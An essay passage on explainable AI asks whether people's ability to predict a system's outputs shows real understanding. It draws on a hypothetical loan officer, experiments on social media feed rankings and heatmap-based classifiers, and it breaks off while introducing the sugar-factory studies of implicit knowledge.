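# Whether Predicting an AI's Outputs Shows Understanding of the System

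## Why prediction is used as a test of understanding, and what it can miss

Researchers in explainable AI try to make AI systems understandable to people, and one of their most common ways to measure success is to ask people to predict a system's outputs. The researcher shows a person an input, such as a loan application or a film review, and asks what the system will output. The share of correct answers serves as a measure of how well the person understands the system. The method costs little, produces a number, and does not rely on people to judge their own understanding. But a person can predict a system's outputs well and still be wrong about how it works.

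A hypothetical loan officer works with an automated system that ignores income and approves applicants who have never missed a debt payment. She believes it approves applicants who earn more than $40,000 a year. After some months, she can predict its decisions correctly more than nine times in ten, because most people in her town who earn more than $40,000 have also kept up their payments. Experiments have found real people who predict a system's outputs well while misunderstanding how it works, including users of a social media feed.

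### The terms

Each morning the officer sees an input and predicts what the AI will output. Researchers call this task forward simulation, and they call a system simulatable when people can predict its outputs. In a variant called counterfactual prediction, the person says how the output would differ if the input changed in a stated way. For example, if the system has rejected an applicant, the person says whether it would still have rejected her if she had earned $20,000 more.

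The officer answers from her mental model, meaning the beliefs a person uses to work out what a system will do. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) equates a mental model with the user's understanding of the system, which makes it sound like something a person either has or lacks. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, describe mental models as partial, changing and sometimes inaccurate. That description suits the officer better, because she has a mental model but it is false. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) says that a good mental model helps the user to predict the system and also to know its limits and boundary conditions. The officer can predict the system, but she doesn't know its limits or boundary conditions.

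Functional understanding is knowing which outputs follow from which inputs. Mechanistic understanding is knowing what the system uses and what steps it takes to reach its output. Psychologists use "functional" differently. In *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld use it to refer to purposes. For example, the functional explanation of an alarm clock's beep is that it wakes the owner, and the mechanistic explanation is that a circuit has closed between a power source and a buzzer. In work on explainable AI, the word more often refers to inputs and outputs. The officer's understanding is functional in that sense, though it covers little beyond ordinary applicants.

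### From predicting to understanding why

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) introduced the prediction tests in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that researchers judged whether a system was interpretable on a "you'll know it when you see it" basis, and proposed experiments that could replace such judgments. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation of the model, and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In the original version of counterfactual simulation, people receive an input, an output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Doshi-Velez and Kim made only a modest claim for these tests. Their worked example concerns whether a person has correctly understood what the model's output is, which is less than understanding why the model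 produced it.

Hase and Bansal (2020) went further in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They called a model simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs, and wrote that this property is useful because "it indicates that a person understands why a model produces the outputs it does." This is the inference under debate. Block and Ragan (2020) drew nearly the same one in *Micro-entries*, writing that users who predict a system's outputs correctly and consistently should have a more complete mental model. But they added that simple prediction tasks may not show whether people know why the predicted result will happen, and recommended that researchers also collect confidence ratings and explanations in people's own words. A more recent experiment, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), openly presents the inference as an assumption and narrows it to cases where neither background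 knowledge nor visual intuition can help. In those cases, people who predict above chance must have learned something about the underlying rule. This claim is much weaker than saying that they understand why the model produces its outputs, and it is easier to defend.

The method has spread despite these reservations. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found forward simulation among the most prominent tests of people's objective understanding, with finance the most common setting. Some researchers now run the test without people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trained one model to imitate another, once with explanations and once without, and used the difference in accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations would be to humans. This requires a further inference,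 from what a machine can predict to what a person would understand.

### What the score leaves out

The gap between predicting and understanding can be put exactly. Let f be the rule the system follows, so that f(x) is its output on input x, and let g be the rule the person believes it follows. If the person answers by g, then

accuracy = P( g(x) = f(x) ), for x drawn at random from the test set.

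Inputs outside the test set do not enter into this quantity. Nor does the way the system gets from x to f(x).

For the loan officer, f approves everyone with no missed payments and g approves everyone who earns more than $40,000. Suppose that 100 ordinary applicants divide like this:

| Applicants | Number | System's decision | Officer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income, no missed payments | 60 | Approve | Approve |
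| Lower income, missed payments | 32 | Reject | Reject |
| Higher income, missed payments | 5 | Reject | Approve |
| Lower income, no missed payments | 3 | Approve | Reject |

The two rules agree on 92 applicants, so the officer scores 92 percent on average. On a test of 20 applicants drawn at random from a large pool of such people, she has about a 19 percent chance (0.92 to the power 20) of getting every one right and about a 79 percent chance of getting at least 18 right. Twenty is a realistic test length, since participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* also made 20 test predictions.

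A colleague who knows the true rule but carelessly misreads 8 percent of applications would have total scores with exactly the same distribution as the officer's. A tester who looks only at totals therefore can't tell the two apart, however many ordinary applicants are used. The eight applicants in the bottom two rows separate them quickly, because the officer gets all of them wrong and the colleague still gets about 92 percent right. These eight are diagnostic items, test inputs on which two rival beliefs about the system lead to different predictions. The officer's income rule is a surface heuristic, a rule that matches the system's outputs on most of the cases tested but isn't the rule the system follows.

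Counterfactual questions can produce many diagnostic items. If the same 100 applicants each had an income on the other side of $40,000 but the same payment record, the system's decisions would all stay the same. If the officer kept to her rule, her predictions would all flip, and she would be right about only 8 applicants. Her accuracy would fall because the edit breaks the link between income and payment record that made her rule look good. An edit that changed both together would preserve the link, and she would still score well.

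A change in the population can lower accuracy in the same way, without any edits. If the bank opens a branch next to a university, where 40 of every 100 applicants have low incomes and clean records, the officer's accuracy there cannot exceed 60 percent, even though neither her rule nor the system's has changed. A transfer test uses inputs unlike those the person learned from.

Hase and Bansal used this kind of safeguard in their own experiment, which shows how much a test can depend on the choice of items. They asked 32 trained undergraduates to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to classify people as earning more or less than $50,000. The review classifier was right on about 81 percent of its test set. A person who judged every review correctly and assumed that the classifier would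 too could therefore have matched it about 81 percent of the time while knowing nothing about it. So the experimenters chose items on which the classifier was right half the time, which meant that the same strategy would be right only 50 percent of the time. With the items balanced, participants who had seen example predictions but no explanations averaged about 63 percent on the reviews and 71 percent on the census records.

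In the original form of forward simulation, the person sees an explanation of the same case they have to predict, and some explanations give the answer away. For example, LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple linear model around a single input, reports a predicted probability that reveals the likely output. To avoid this problem, the forward test had participants study explanations of one set of cases and predict the outputs for another.

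Under these conditions, few of the five explanation methods clearly helped. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by about 11 percentage points. A method that compares each input with a typical example, or prototype, raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by about 9.5 points, but its estimated effect on forward simulation was slightly negative. The confidence intervals are wide enough that this difference could be chance, but if it is real, the two kinds of prediction task do not measure the same thing.

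Balancing of this kind guards against one rival belief, that the system gets things right. Different items would be needed to expose the belief that the review classifier merely counts favorable words. Testers can write diagnostic items only for beliefs they have thought of. One way to find out what a person believes is an explanation test, in which the person states the rule or mechanism behind the outputs. The officer's answer would quickly reveal her belief.

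The formula also omits how the system computes its output, and this gap would remain even if a person scored 100 percent on every possible input. If the officer learns the true rule, she knows which facts about an applicant make a difference, which is part of mechanistic understanding. But she still cannot say whether the system checks the payment record with one line of code or with thousands of learned numerical weights that have the same effect. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, who points out that a slide rule, made of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, can reproduce human skill at multiplication, "but that is not how most humans multiply." *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about models in biology. A simulation can reproduce an observation, but many different mechanisms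 may be consistent with that observation.

### Three accounts of understanding

How much the omissions matter depends on what understanding is. The literature contains at least three accounts of understanding, and the significance of the officer's 92 percent depends on which one is used.

On the most permissive account, functional understanding is enough if it serves the user's purposes. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) makes much of the case for this view. A subway map helps passengers partly because it distorts distances and the paths of tunnels. Scientific models often contain falsehoods too, but they still give understanding when they are "true enough", a phrase the paper takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A model can be true enough because it is approximately right, departs from the truth in ways that do not matter, or fails only on cases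 nobody cares about. Methods like LIME offer this sort of understanding of an AI system by varying the input and recording how the decision changes, without examining the computation in between. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the idea. It measures understanding by the distance between a model's function and the person's approximation of it, defines perfect understanding as 100 percent accuracy on that measurement, and counts knowledge of the mechanism, such as which features matter, as knowledge of the same function.

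If this account is right, a high score nearly amounts to understanding, provided that the test inputs resemble those the person will meet. The income rule is enough for an officer who only needs to tell people at the counter what to expect, but it would give the wrong answer to an auditor who must find out whether the system discriminates against the poor. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) says more generally that whether understanding is adequate depends on who needs it, what it is about and what it is for.

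Yet even *The Pragmatic Turn* holds that using a simplified model properly requires knowing where it is reliable and where it fails. The officer does not meet this condition because she does not know that her rule fails for high earners with missed payments, and a score of 92 percent gives her little reason to look.

Some evidence suggests that users can do without knowing the mechanism. Rismani and colleagues had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant whose suggestions sometimes contained planted spelling or grammar errors. Half the design resembles a comparison of functional with mechanistic understanding: some participants watched a video on how to use the assistant, and others watched one that also explained how it works. The second group understood the system better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers suspect that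 the explanation made people trust the assistant too much. This evidence is limited, since the errors were planted and the sample was small. In an eight-person pilot, the difference had gone the other way, with errors in 22 percent of the suggestions accepted by those who had learned only how to use the assistant, against 11 percent for the others. The experiment does show that people can know more about how a system works without being better at noticing its mistakes, so an error-detection test, which checks whether a person notices when the output is wrong, measures a separate ability.

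Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, break understanding down into abilities. They distinguish six and arrange them in a pyramid, with the less demanding ones lower down:

- recognizing what an output means
- assessing whether it is adequate
- predicting what the system will output
- intervening to change the result, and, on the same level, explaining how the result comes about
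- designing such a system

The order is a tendency, so a person may have a higher ability without a lower one. For instance, someone who knows little about hiring may be able to explain how a system ranked an applicant but not to judge whether the ranking was appropriate. They hold that people can learn to predict a system's outputs by watching inputs and outputs alone, without causal knowledge of how one becomes the other, although in practice accurate prediction often takes some insight into the process.

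A high score is therefore good evidence that someone can predict the system's outputs, but weak evidence that they can change or explain them. When a rejected applicant asks the officer what to do, she advises him to earn more. He finds a better-paid job and applies again, but the system rejects him again because of the payments he missed. The officer can predict the system's decisions, but she can't tell what would change them, and any explanation she gave him would be false.

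Speith and colleagues consider the objection that people might show an ability without any understanding. They reply that a lucky guesser does not really predict, and that researchers can catch lucky guessers by asking about a range of counterfactual cases. The officer is a harder case because she is reliable, and will keep being right about nine ordinary applicants in ten as long as the town stays the same. Counterfactual questions would still catch her, provided they vary income and payment record separately. Speith and colleagues concede that on a more demanding philosophical view of understanding, tests of ability are only fallible proxies for it.

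Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, hold such a view. For them, understanding a domain consists in having a mental model that captures the domain's structure and so makes it possible to predict and compress the data. Prediction and compression go together because whatever a person can predict need not be stored separately. They borrow a formula from information theory: a model M compresses data D if

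L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D),

where L is a length in bits. The left side adds the cost of storing the model to the cost of storing whatever the model gets wrong.

The officer's rule passes this test easily. Recording 100 yes-or-no decisions takes 100 bits. With the income rule, she only needs to record which eight of the 100 are exceptions, which takes about 37 bits plus the short rule itself. She has clearly grasped some structure, but Queloz and Beckmann would ask what it is the structure of. They imagine a stenographer who shortens an astronomer's records of the planets by exploiting patterns in the notation, and who learns nothing about the planets by doing so. Similarly, the officer has found a pattern in the people of her town, among whom income and prompt payment go together, rather than in the system.

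On this account, accurate prediction is one of five signs by which people recognize understanding in one another. The others are explaining from principles, solving hard cases, handling counterfactuals, and making errors that follow a pattern. Queloz and Beckmann call the ability to forecast new data the most direct evidence of a good model, but warn that two people with the same track record may organize their knowledge differently, and that the difference shows only in new and counterfactual cases. A high score therefore makes it more likely that the person understands, but doesn't prove it.

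Not all of the other signs count against the officer. Her errors all concern high earners who have missed payments or low earners who have not, so a tester who took patterned errors as a sign of understanding would give her credit for them. By looking at which applicants she got wrong, a tester could also work out the rule she was using.

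## Predicting a social media feed with the wrong rule in mind

Some people in an experiment on social media feeds were in the loan officer's position. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts and asked them to work out how an algorithm had ordered it. The researchers tested people's predictions and then asked what rule they had used. The results therefore show how often people predict well with a wrong rule.

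### The experiment

Each participant worked with one of 25 ranking algorithms, so about 50 people tried each. Some algorithms were simple, such as one that put the posts with the most likes on top. Others relied on neural networks, including one that ranked posts by writing quality, as rated by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The posts came from the home feeds of real Twitter/X users. Participants could see each post's text, date, and counts of likes, replies, retweets and views.

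In the exposure phase, participants studied a feed of 12 posts for at least a minute. Six posts came from the top of the algorithm's ranking and six from the bottom, and participants could add more. In the practice phase, they saw ten pairs of posts, chose the one they thought the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each choice whether they were right. The test phase consisted of 30 more pairs without feedback. Participants earned a bonus of ten cents for every correct answer beyond the fifteenth, since guessing would get about 15 right.

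The researchers made every pair from one post in the top eighth of the ranking and one in the bottom eighth. Participants therefore didn't have to choose between posts with similar rankings, but the wide gap also helped some wrong rules produce correct predictions.

After the test, participants described in their own words how they thought the feed worked, which amounts to an explanation test. Two of the researchers compared each description with the real algorithm and scored the match as 0 (none), 1 (weak), 2 (strong) or 3 (complete). Their scores agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

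### Three conditions for prediction

Popowski and colleagues wanted to show that people can predict even very complex algorithms, as long as the idea behind the algorithm suits the human mind. They argue that people build a mental model in three steps. They recognize what the system responds to, combine what they have noticed into an idea, and apply that idea to new cases. Each step places a condition on the algorithm:

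- It must be available, meaning that the idea behind it comes easily to mind. Ranking by likes qualifies, since every post displays its likes. Ranking by the share of commas in a post's punctuation does not, because hardly anyone thinks of counting commas.
- It must be compact, meaning that people can hold it in mind as a single idea. Writing quality is one idea. The number of likes minus twenty times the number of retweets, all divided by the number of views, is not.
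- It must be aligned, meaning that a person who applies the idea gets the same results as the algorithm. Ranking by likes is aligned, but it stops being so if the researchers randomly swap some of the posts, as they did in one version.

Their theory is that people can predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it meets all three conditions. The results fit this theory well. Participants averaged 85 percent on the algorithms that met all three and 54 percent on the rest. Average accuracy was at least 79.6 percent for each of the five algorithms in the first group and at most 61.6 percent for each of the other 20. Meeting only one or two of the conditions brought no detectable benefit. Computational complexity mattered much less. People could predict a feed that a neural network had ranked by severe toxicity, but not one ranked by a count of first-person pronouns.

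The theory's claim that people will predict an algorithm correctly if they recognize the idea behind it and apply that idea with the same results is close to true by definition. Its claim that people can't predict accurately when a condition fails could more easily be wrong. In an earlier version of the experiment, people predicted one algorithm well above chance although the researchers had classed it as not compact. It ranked posts by the ratio of likes to views, and many participants used rules unrelated to that ratio. The researchers left this algorithm out of the final study, partly because its rankings agreed so often with those of more obvious rules. The gap between 85 and 54 percent might have been narrower if they had kept algorithms of this kind.

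The setting was also simpler than a real feed. Participants had one sitting, the algorithm never changed, and all the posts were about politics. Few of the 25 algorithms resembled the ones that platforms use, which combine many signals and so probably fail the second condition.

### High scores from wrong rules

In general, people with better rules made better predictions. Those whose stated rule matched the algorithm completely averaged 97.5 percent, those with a strong match averaged 90 percent, and those whose rule was wholly wrong averaged 55 percent. But a high score did not always mean that someone had found the rule. Of all participants, 8 percent scored 80 percent or more with a rule that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all, and 17 percent scored 70 percent or more with such a rule.

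One of these participants had a feed that ranked posts by the formula combining likes, retweets and views. She wrote, "I basically just put the post with the lower word count at the top," and she got 87 percent right. Two others had a feed that favored posts with many first-person pronouns, such as "I" and "we". They believed it pushed down posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old, but their predictions were nearly perfect.

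Lucky guessing cannot explain many of these scores. A person who guessed on all 30 pairs would have less than one chance in a thousand of getting 24 or more right. If 1,250 people guessed, about one would reach 80 percent, but about 100 participants reached it with a poor rule.

What helped them was correlation between features of the posts. If posts with many likes also tend to have many retweets, a person who ranks by retweets will often match an algorithm that ranks by likes. Popowski and colleagues measured how often various rival rules would have put the two posts of a pair in the same order as the algorithm did:

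| What the feed ranked by | Rival rule | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | Retweets, replies or views | 100% |
| Writing quality | Least toxic posts first | 85% |
| Formula with likes, retweets and views | Right-wing posts first | 79% |
| Factual presentation | Least toxic posts first | 77% |
| Most recent | Right-wing posts first | 72% |

In the feed ranked by likes, a rule about retweets would have given the same answer as the true rule for every pair. A person who thought the feed was ranked by retweets would have scored as well as one who knew it was ranked by likes, and ten rounds of feedback would have given her no reason to change her mind. This is partly because the researchers chose extreme pairs. Posts in the top eighth by likes are so much more popular than posts in the bottom eighth that they lead on the other counts as well. A pair would have been diagnostic if,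 for example, one post had 500 likes and 40 retweets and the other had 450 likes and 60 retweets, because the two rules would then have led to different predictions.

Feedback can also fail to expose a wrong rule when the correlation is weaker. Someone who puts right-wing posts first in the feed ranked by the formula will be right on 79 percent of pairs. In ten practice pairs, that person has about a 65 percent chance of making at most two mistakes, which are easy to blame on carelessness or an imperfect algorithm. The participants regularly kept wrong rules that gave the correct answer about 70 percent of the time.

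In a follow-up to the earlier version of the experiment, the researchers selected posts so that the ratio of likes to views no longer correlated with the features participants had mentioned. Accuracy fell, much as the loan officer's would at the university branch. This is stronger evidence than the table because the researchers tested the effect of the correlations directly.

How many of the high scorers had a wrong rule? Popowski and colleagues do not give this figure, but their other numbers set a lower limit. Eight percent of 1,250 is about 100 people who scored at least 80 percent with a weak match or none. Only 133 people in the whole experiment had a strong or complete match. Even if every one of them scored at least 80 percent, the share of high scorers with a wrong rule would be

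100 / (100 + 133) ≈ 43 percent.

Even if the 8 percent was rounded up from 7.5 percent, 41 percent of high scorers had the wrong rule, so the share was at least two in five. It was higher if some of the 133 scored below 80 percent.

The calculation counts weak matches as wrong, although some were partly right. It also assumes that people described the rules they really used. The result depends on the mix of algorithms, too. Four-fifths were ones that the researchers expected people to be unable to predict, which kept down the number of people with a good rule. A study of feeds ranked simply by date or likes could find a much smaller share.

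Still, wrong rules were common even among people who had a predictable algorithm. Of the 133 people with a good match, 125 were among the roughly 250 whose algorithms met all three conditions. About half of that group therefore had a good match (the paper gives 61 percent, which does not fit these counts). People with a strong or complete match averaged between 90 and 97.5 percent accuracy, and the whole group averaged 85 percent, so the other half must have averaged between about 72 and 80 percent. Much of the accuracy on predictable algorithms thus came from people who had found little or none of the rule.

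Participants who got the rule wrong tended to choose features that every post displays and that they associate with social media. Among those whose feed ignored engagement (likes, replies, retweets and views), 44 percent thought that engagement mattered. Among those whose feed ignored the date, 19 percent thought that the date mattered. This tendency may also explain why the ranking by likes was significantly easier to predict than any other, since many people would have guessed something close to it before seeing any posts.

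More than 50 participants described adding features to their rule after getting practice questions wrong, which made some of the rules vaguer. One participant's final rule involved views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden, but the participant didn't say how these combined. Such a rule is hard to refute, because some combination of the features would fit almost any ranking. For the same reason, it offers little help with a new pair of posts in which one has more views and the other is more recent.

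### Doing the AI's task oneself

A person can also predict an AI's outputs without any theory of how it works. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a language model that decides whether a post is about politics. To predict its answer, a person only has to decide whether the post is about politics.

Suppose that the person and the AI are each right 95 percent of the time on this yes-or-no question, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right and when both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

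0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

The person would score 90.5 percent on a prediction task, about as well as the loan officer, while knowing nothing about the AI except what its task is. That figure assumes their errors are independent, but if each is wrong on 5 percent of the items, they must agree on at least 90 percent however their errors overlap. The person is using the surface heuristic that the AI gives the right answer, which fails exactly when the AI is wrong. With independent errors, the person predicts only one in twenty of the AI's mistakes, and only by making the same mistake.

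Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used the general form of this calculation to compare human and machine vision. Two observers with accuracies p and q will both be right or both be wrong, by chance alone, with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

To see whether two observers have more in common than high accuracy, they subtract the agreement expected from the observers' accuracy alone from the observed agreement, then divide by the largest possible improvement. On that scale, two observers who are each right 95 percent of the time and agree 90.5 percent of the time score zero. A tester could correct a prediction score in a similar way, after measuring how well the person does the task unaided.

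Some evidence suggests that people take this shortcut without prompting. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people who have no explanation of an AI expect it to decide as they would. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, found this tendency in economic decisions about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. Participants made their own choices, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for accuracy. Although they were all predicting the same system, their predictions leaned toward their own choices. Participants with more experience of generative AI were no more accurate.

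These decisions have no answer that is right for everyone, and GPT-4o's choices differed from those of most participants, so the shortcut led people to wrong predictions. On a task that has a correct answer and that both people and the AI do well, the same shortcut would have earned them high scores.

Experimenters can therefore weaken the shortcut by choosing a task that people do badly. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) asked people to predict the outputs of two models that sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. People classify such reviews correctly only about 60 percent of the time, while the two models were right 88 and 90 percent of the time. By the formula above, a person who judged each review and expected the model to agree would match either model on about 58 percent of reviews. Participants who saw no explanations scored 53 percent on one model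 and 57 percent on the other, so their scores are no evidence that they had learned anything about the models. On an easier task, participants who knew just as little about the models might have scored 90 percent.

The same experiment includes an example of the opposite problem, where people learned something that their prediction scores didn't reflect. The simpler of the two models gave each word a numerical weight. Participants who had seen these weights during training predicted the model hardly better than those who had not. But they were better at editing reviews to make the model less sure of its verdict, lowering its confidence by an average of 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the others. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few links between words and outputs, which they can use when editing, without understanding how all the words combine to produce a verdict.

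Another safeguard is to balance the test items, as Hase and Bansal did, so that the AI is right on only half of them. But Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that balancing can fail if the predictor and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. They used language models in place of people to predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several sets of texts, the language models scored above 70 percent with only a description of the task and the names of the categories, and no information about the classifier. To score 70 percent on a balanced test, a predictor must match at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors, even if it matches all of its correct answers. The same texts presumably misled both the language models and the classifiers.

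People may share fewer mistakes with an AI than one language model shares with another. Geirhos and colleagues found that people and image-recognition networks made errors on the same pictures only slightly more often than expected by chance. For text, Poché and colleagues recommend using unfamiliar or difficult tasks and including extra items that the AI gets wrong. In their experiments, explanations of the classifier made the clearest difference when the categories, such as anger and annoyance, were so easy to confuse that predictors could not do well by classifying the text themselves.

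### Does a mental model have to describe the internals?

Popowski and colleagues can answer doubts about whether their participants understood the algorithms, because they set out to measure functional mental models. They argue that a mental model need not describe a system's internals, as long as it captures the behavior that matters to the user. For example, people can work a refrigerator's controls without knowing the thermodynamics of cooling.

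This is a good defense of some participants. Someone who realizes that the feed puts the most toxic posts on top, but has never heard of the neural network that rates toxicity, has the right rule for a reader's purposes. The defense works poorly for the woman who ranked posts by length, because the algorithm did not use length, so her rule was not a simplified version of its rule. Popowski and colleagues say that a mental model must let users work out how a system would react if they changed their inputs. If she cut one of her posts in half to move it up the feed, it would stay where it was, unless the shorter text happened to attract different numbers of likes, retweets or views. Her mental model therefore also fails by their standard. The test did not reveal this because it included no edited versions of posts.

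The researchers suggest that future experiments include such tasks, for example by testing whether people can change a post so that it ranks higher or tell if the algorithm uses a particular feature. They concede that explaining an algorithm's behavior or predicting its errors may require more than their participants needed. They write that people often have to understand the internals to detect errors, so that they know what the algorithm does when it fails to achieve its aim.

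They illustrate the difference with two users of a feed that favors popular posts and pushes down inappropriate ones. Someone browsing for entertainment needs to know only that. Someone who writes about past self-harm, hoping to find others in recovery, may need to know exactly where the algorithm draws the line between appropriate and inappropriate. That person would learn little from a high score on pairs drawn from the top and bottom eighths of the ranking, because those pairs would seldom include posts near the line.

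## Predicting a classifier correctly but naming the wrong rule

In the feed experiment, wrong rules often gave right answers because features of the posts were correlated. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology made such coincidences less likely by inventing both the data and the classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories. Even so, among the participants who had the most accurate explanations, nearly half of those who predicted the classifier well could not name its rule.

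### Curves with a hidden bump

The 200 participants looked at wavy curves and predicted whether an AI would label each one Class A or Class B. The researchers built each curve by drawing a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance, and adding a bump at a random place along it. The bump was a peak in Class A curves and a valley in Class B curves. The AI was a simulated classifier that gave each curve the label it had been built with, so the researchers knew its rule exactly.

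People had no prior beliefs about these curves to help them, as they would with loans or film reviews. They also could not easily spot the bump by eye, because the random walk produces peaks and valleys of about the same size. They needed the heatmap, a colored overlay meant to mark the part of the curve that determined the label. The heatmap showed where the bump was but not whether it was a peak or a valley.

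The heatmap marked the correct stretch of curve for one group, and for the other three the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of the marked stretch covered the bump. Each participant practiced on 20 curves, learning the correct label after each prediction, and then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback.

Afterwards, participants wrote down what pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders counted an answer as right if it mentioned local peaks or troughs, and as wrong if it named something else, such as the curve's overall trend or the position of the colored area. They coded an answer as "none" if the participant had found no pattern or described only the heatmap, for example by writing that the AI "focused on the hot areas". The coders agreed on 173 of the 200 answers (a kappa of 0.745) and settled the rest by discussion.

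| Correctness of heatmap | Average prediction score | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would score 50 percent on average. People with fully correct heatmaps averaged 69 percent, but they tended to score either high or close to 50 percent. The difference between the top two groups could be due to chance, but the drop in scores between the groups with 85 and 70 percent correct heatmaps was statistically significant. In the bottom two groups, nobody scored above 75 percent.

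### Prediction compared with the stated rule

The group with fully correct heatmaps gives the clearest comparison between what people could predict and what they could state:

| Stated rule | Scored 80% or more | Scored below 80% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Wrong | 9 | 22 | 31 |
| None | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 23 | 28 | 51 |

Luck explains almost none of the high scores, since a guesser has about a 0.6 percent chance of getting 16 or more of the 20 curves right.

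Of the 14 people who could name the rule, 12 predicted well, but 11 others predicted well without being able to name it. Overall, 27 percent of the group named the right rule, compared with 52 percent of high scorers and 7 percent of low scorers. In this group, then, a low score was better evidence that a person could not name the rule than a high score was that they could.

People who know the rule can still predict poorly when the heatmap is inaccurate. When heatmaps were 85 percent correct, 17 people named the right rule, but nine of them scored below 80 percent on their predictions. A misplaced heatmap can draw someone's attention to the wrong part of the curve even if they know the rule, so a low score can reflect a fault in the explanation rather than in their mental model. The numbers are small, and the researchers treated this comparison as exploratory.

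They suggest that people who predicted well but named the wrong rule may have learned to use the heatmap without forming an accurate model of the classifier, or may have known the rule without being able to put it into words.

### Learning to use the explanation

Explanations that reveal an AI's answer, as LIME's can, let people predict the AI while learning little about it. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted an AI's labels, such as those for wines described by five attributes. Some saw colored bars showing how strongly each attribute pushed the AI toward one label or the other. Everyone who saw these bars roughly added them up and chose the color with the larger total. One student reasoned, "there is more blue [Label 1] influence, so I will choose Label 1."

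Adding up the bars predicts the AI's output very well, and it requires no beliefs about which wines the AI favors. Some methods for producing the bars guarantee that they sum to the AI's output, so a person who adds them correctly has only read off the answer.

The researchers then tested 335 people online, with and without the explanations. They inferred each person's strategy by fitting a cognitive model, a simulation of memory and reasoning, to the person's answers. When the colored bars disappeared, between 32 and 65 percent of people, depending on the dataset, seemed to keep adding up the influences they remembered. The rest compared a few attributes with past examples instead, which was less accurate. These percentages are rough because, by one standard measure, a small neural network fit the answers of people with colored bars better than the cognitive model did. But even without the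 explanations, people who had trained with them generally predicted better than people who had never seen any, so they had learned something about the AI as well as how to read the display.

Knowing the formula did not guarantee good predictions either. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) showed some of their 340 participants a table of numerical weights that approximated a whole classifier. In an earlier think-aloud study, students had used such tables in two ways. Some multiplied each attribute by its weight and added up the results. Others remembered only the direction of each attribute's effect and judged by eye whether its value was high or low. In simulations fitted to participants' answers, the rough method was right 73.3 percent of the time on wines, and the calculation 48.1 percent, no better than guessing. On mushrooms, where the numbers were easier to handle,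 the calculation was right 62.7 percent of the time and the rough method 52.8 percent.

Other participants saw a decision tree, a branching series of questions such as whether the alcohol content is above 11. They predicted mushroom labels correctly 78.7 percent of the time with the tree in view and 63.9 percent without it, whereas people who had studied weights lost no significant accuracy when the weights disappeared. Everyone found it hard to change a single attribute so that the AI gave a different label. On wines, people who had studied weights succeeded in 43.6 percent of attempts, and people who had studied trees in 26.8 percent.

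Unlike colored bars, the heatmaps in the curve experiment do not reveal the answer. The researchers placed the bumps at random, so the position of the colored area did not indicate the label. Anyone who scored 80 percent must have used the curve itself. One way to do this without knowing the exact rule is to answer "Class A" whenever the curve is high under the colored area. This often works because a peak raises the curve, but it can fail when the random walk has already carried the curve upward before a valley begins.

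The high scorers who named the wrong rule were therefore probably closer to the truth than the woman who ranked posts by word count, because they responded to something near the right feature, even if they did not believe that the AI used it. When asked what the AI used, they might offer a theory about trends that had not affected their own answers.

A counterfactual task could test whether participants understood the rule. The tester could show a Class A curve and ask the participant to redraw it so that the AI would choose Class B. Someone who turned the marked peak into a valley would have shown a grasp of the rule, whatever they had written about it. This would be more informative than removing the heatmap, although testers often remove an explanation to find out whether people depend on it. Without the heatmap, even someone who knew the rule would struggle to find the bump.

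### Knowing a rule without being able to state it

Psychologists have studied skill without words for decades, and a simulated sugar factory became one of their standard examples. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people manage computer-simulated systems of this kind. In the factory, the manager chose a number of workers on each turn and tried to keep sugar output at a target. The program followed the equation

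P(t) = 2W(t) − P(t−1),

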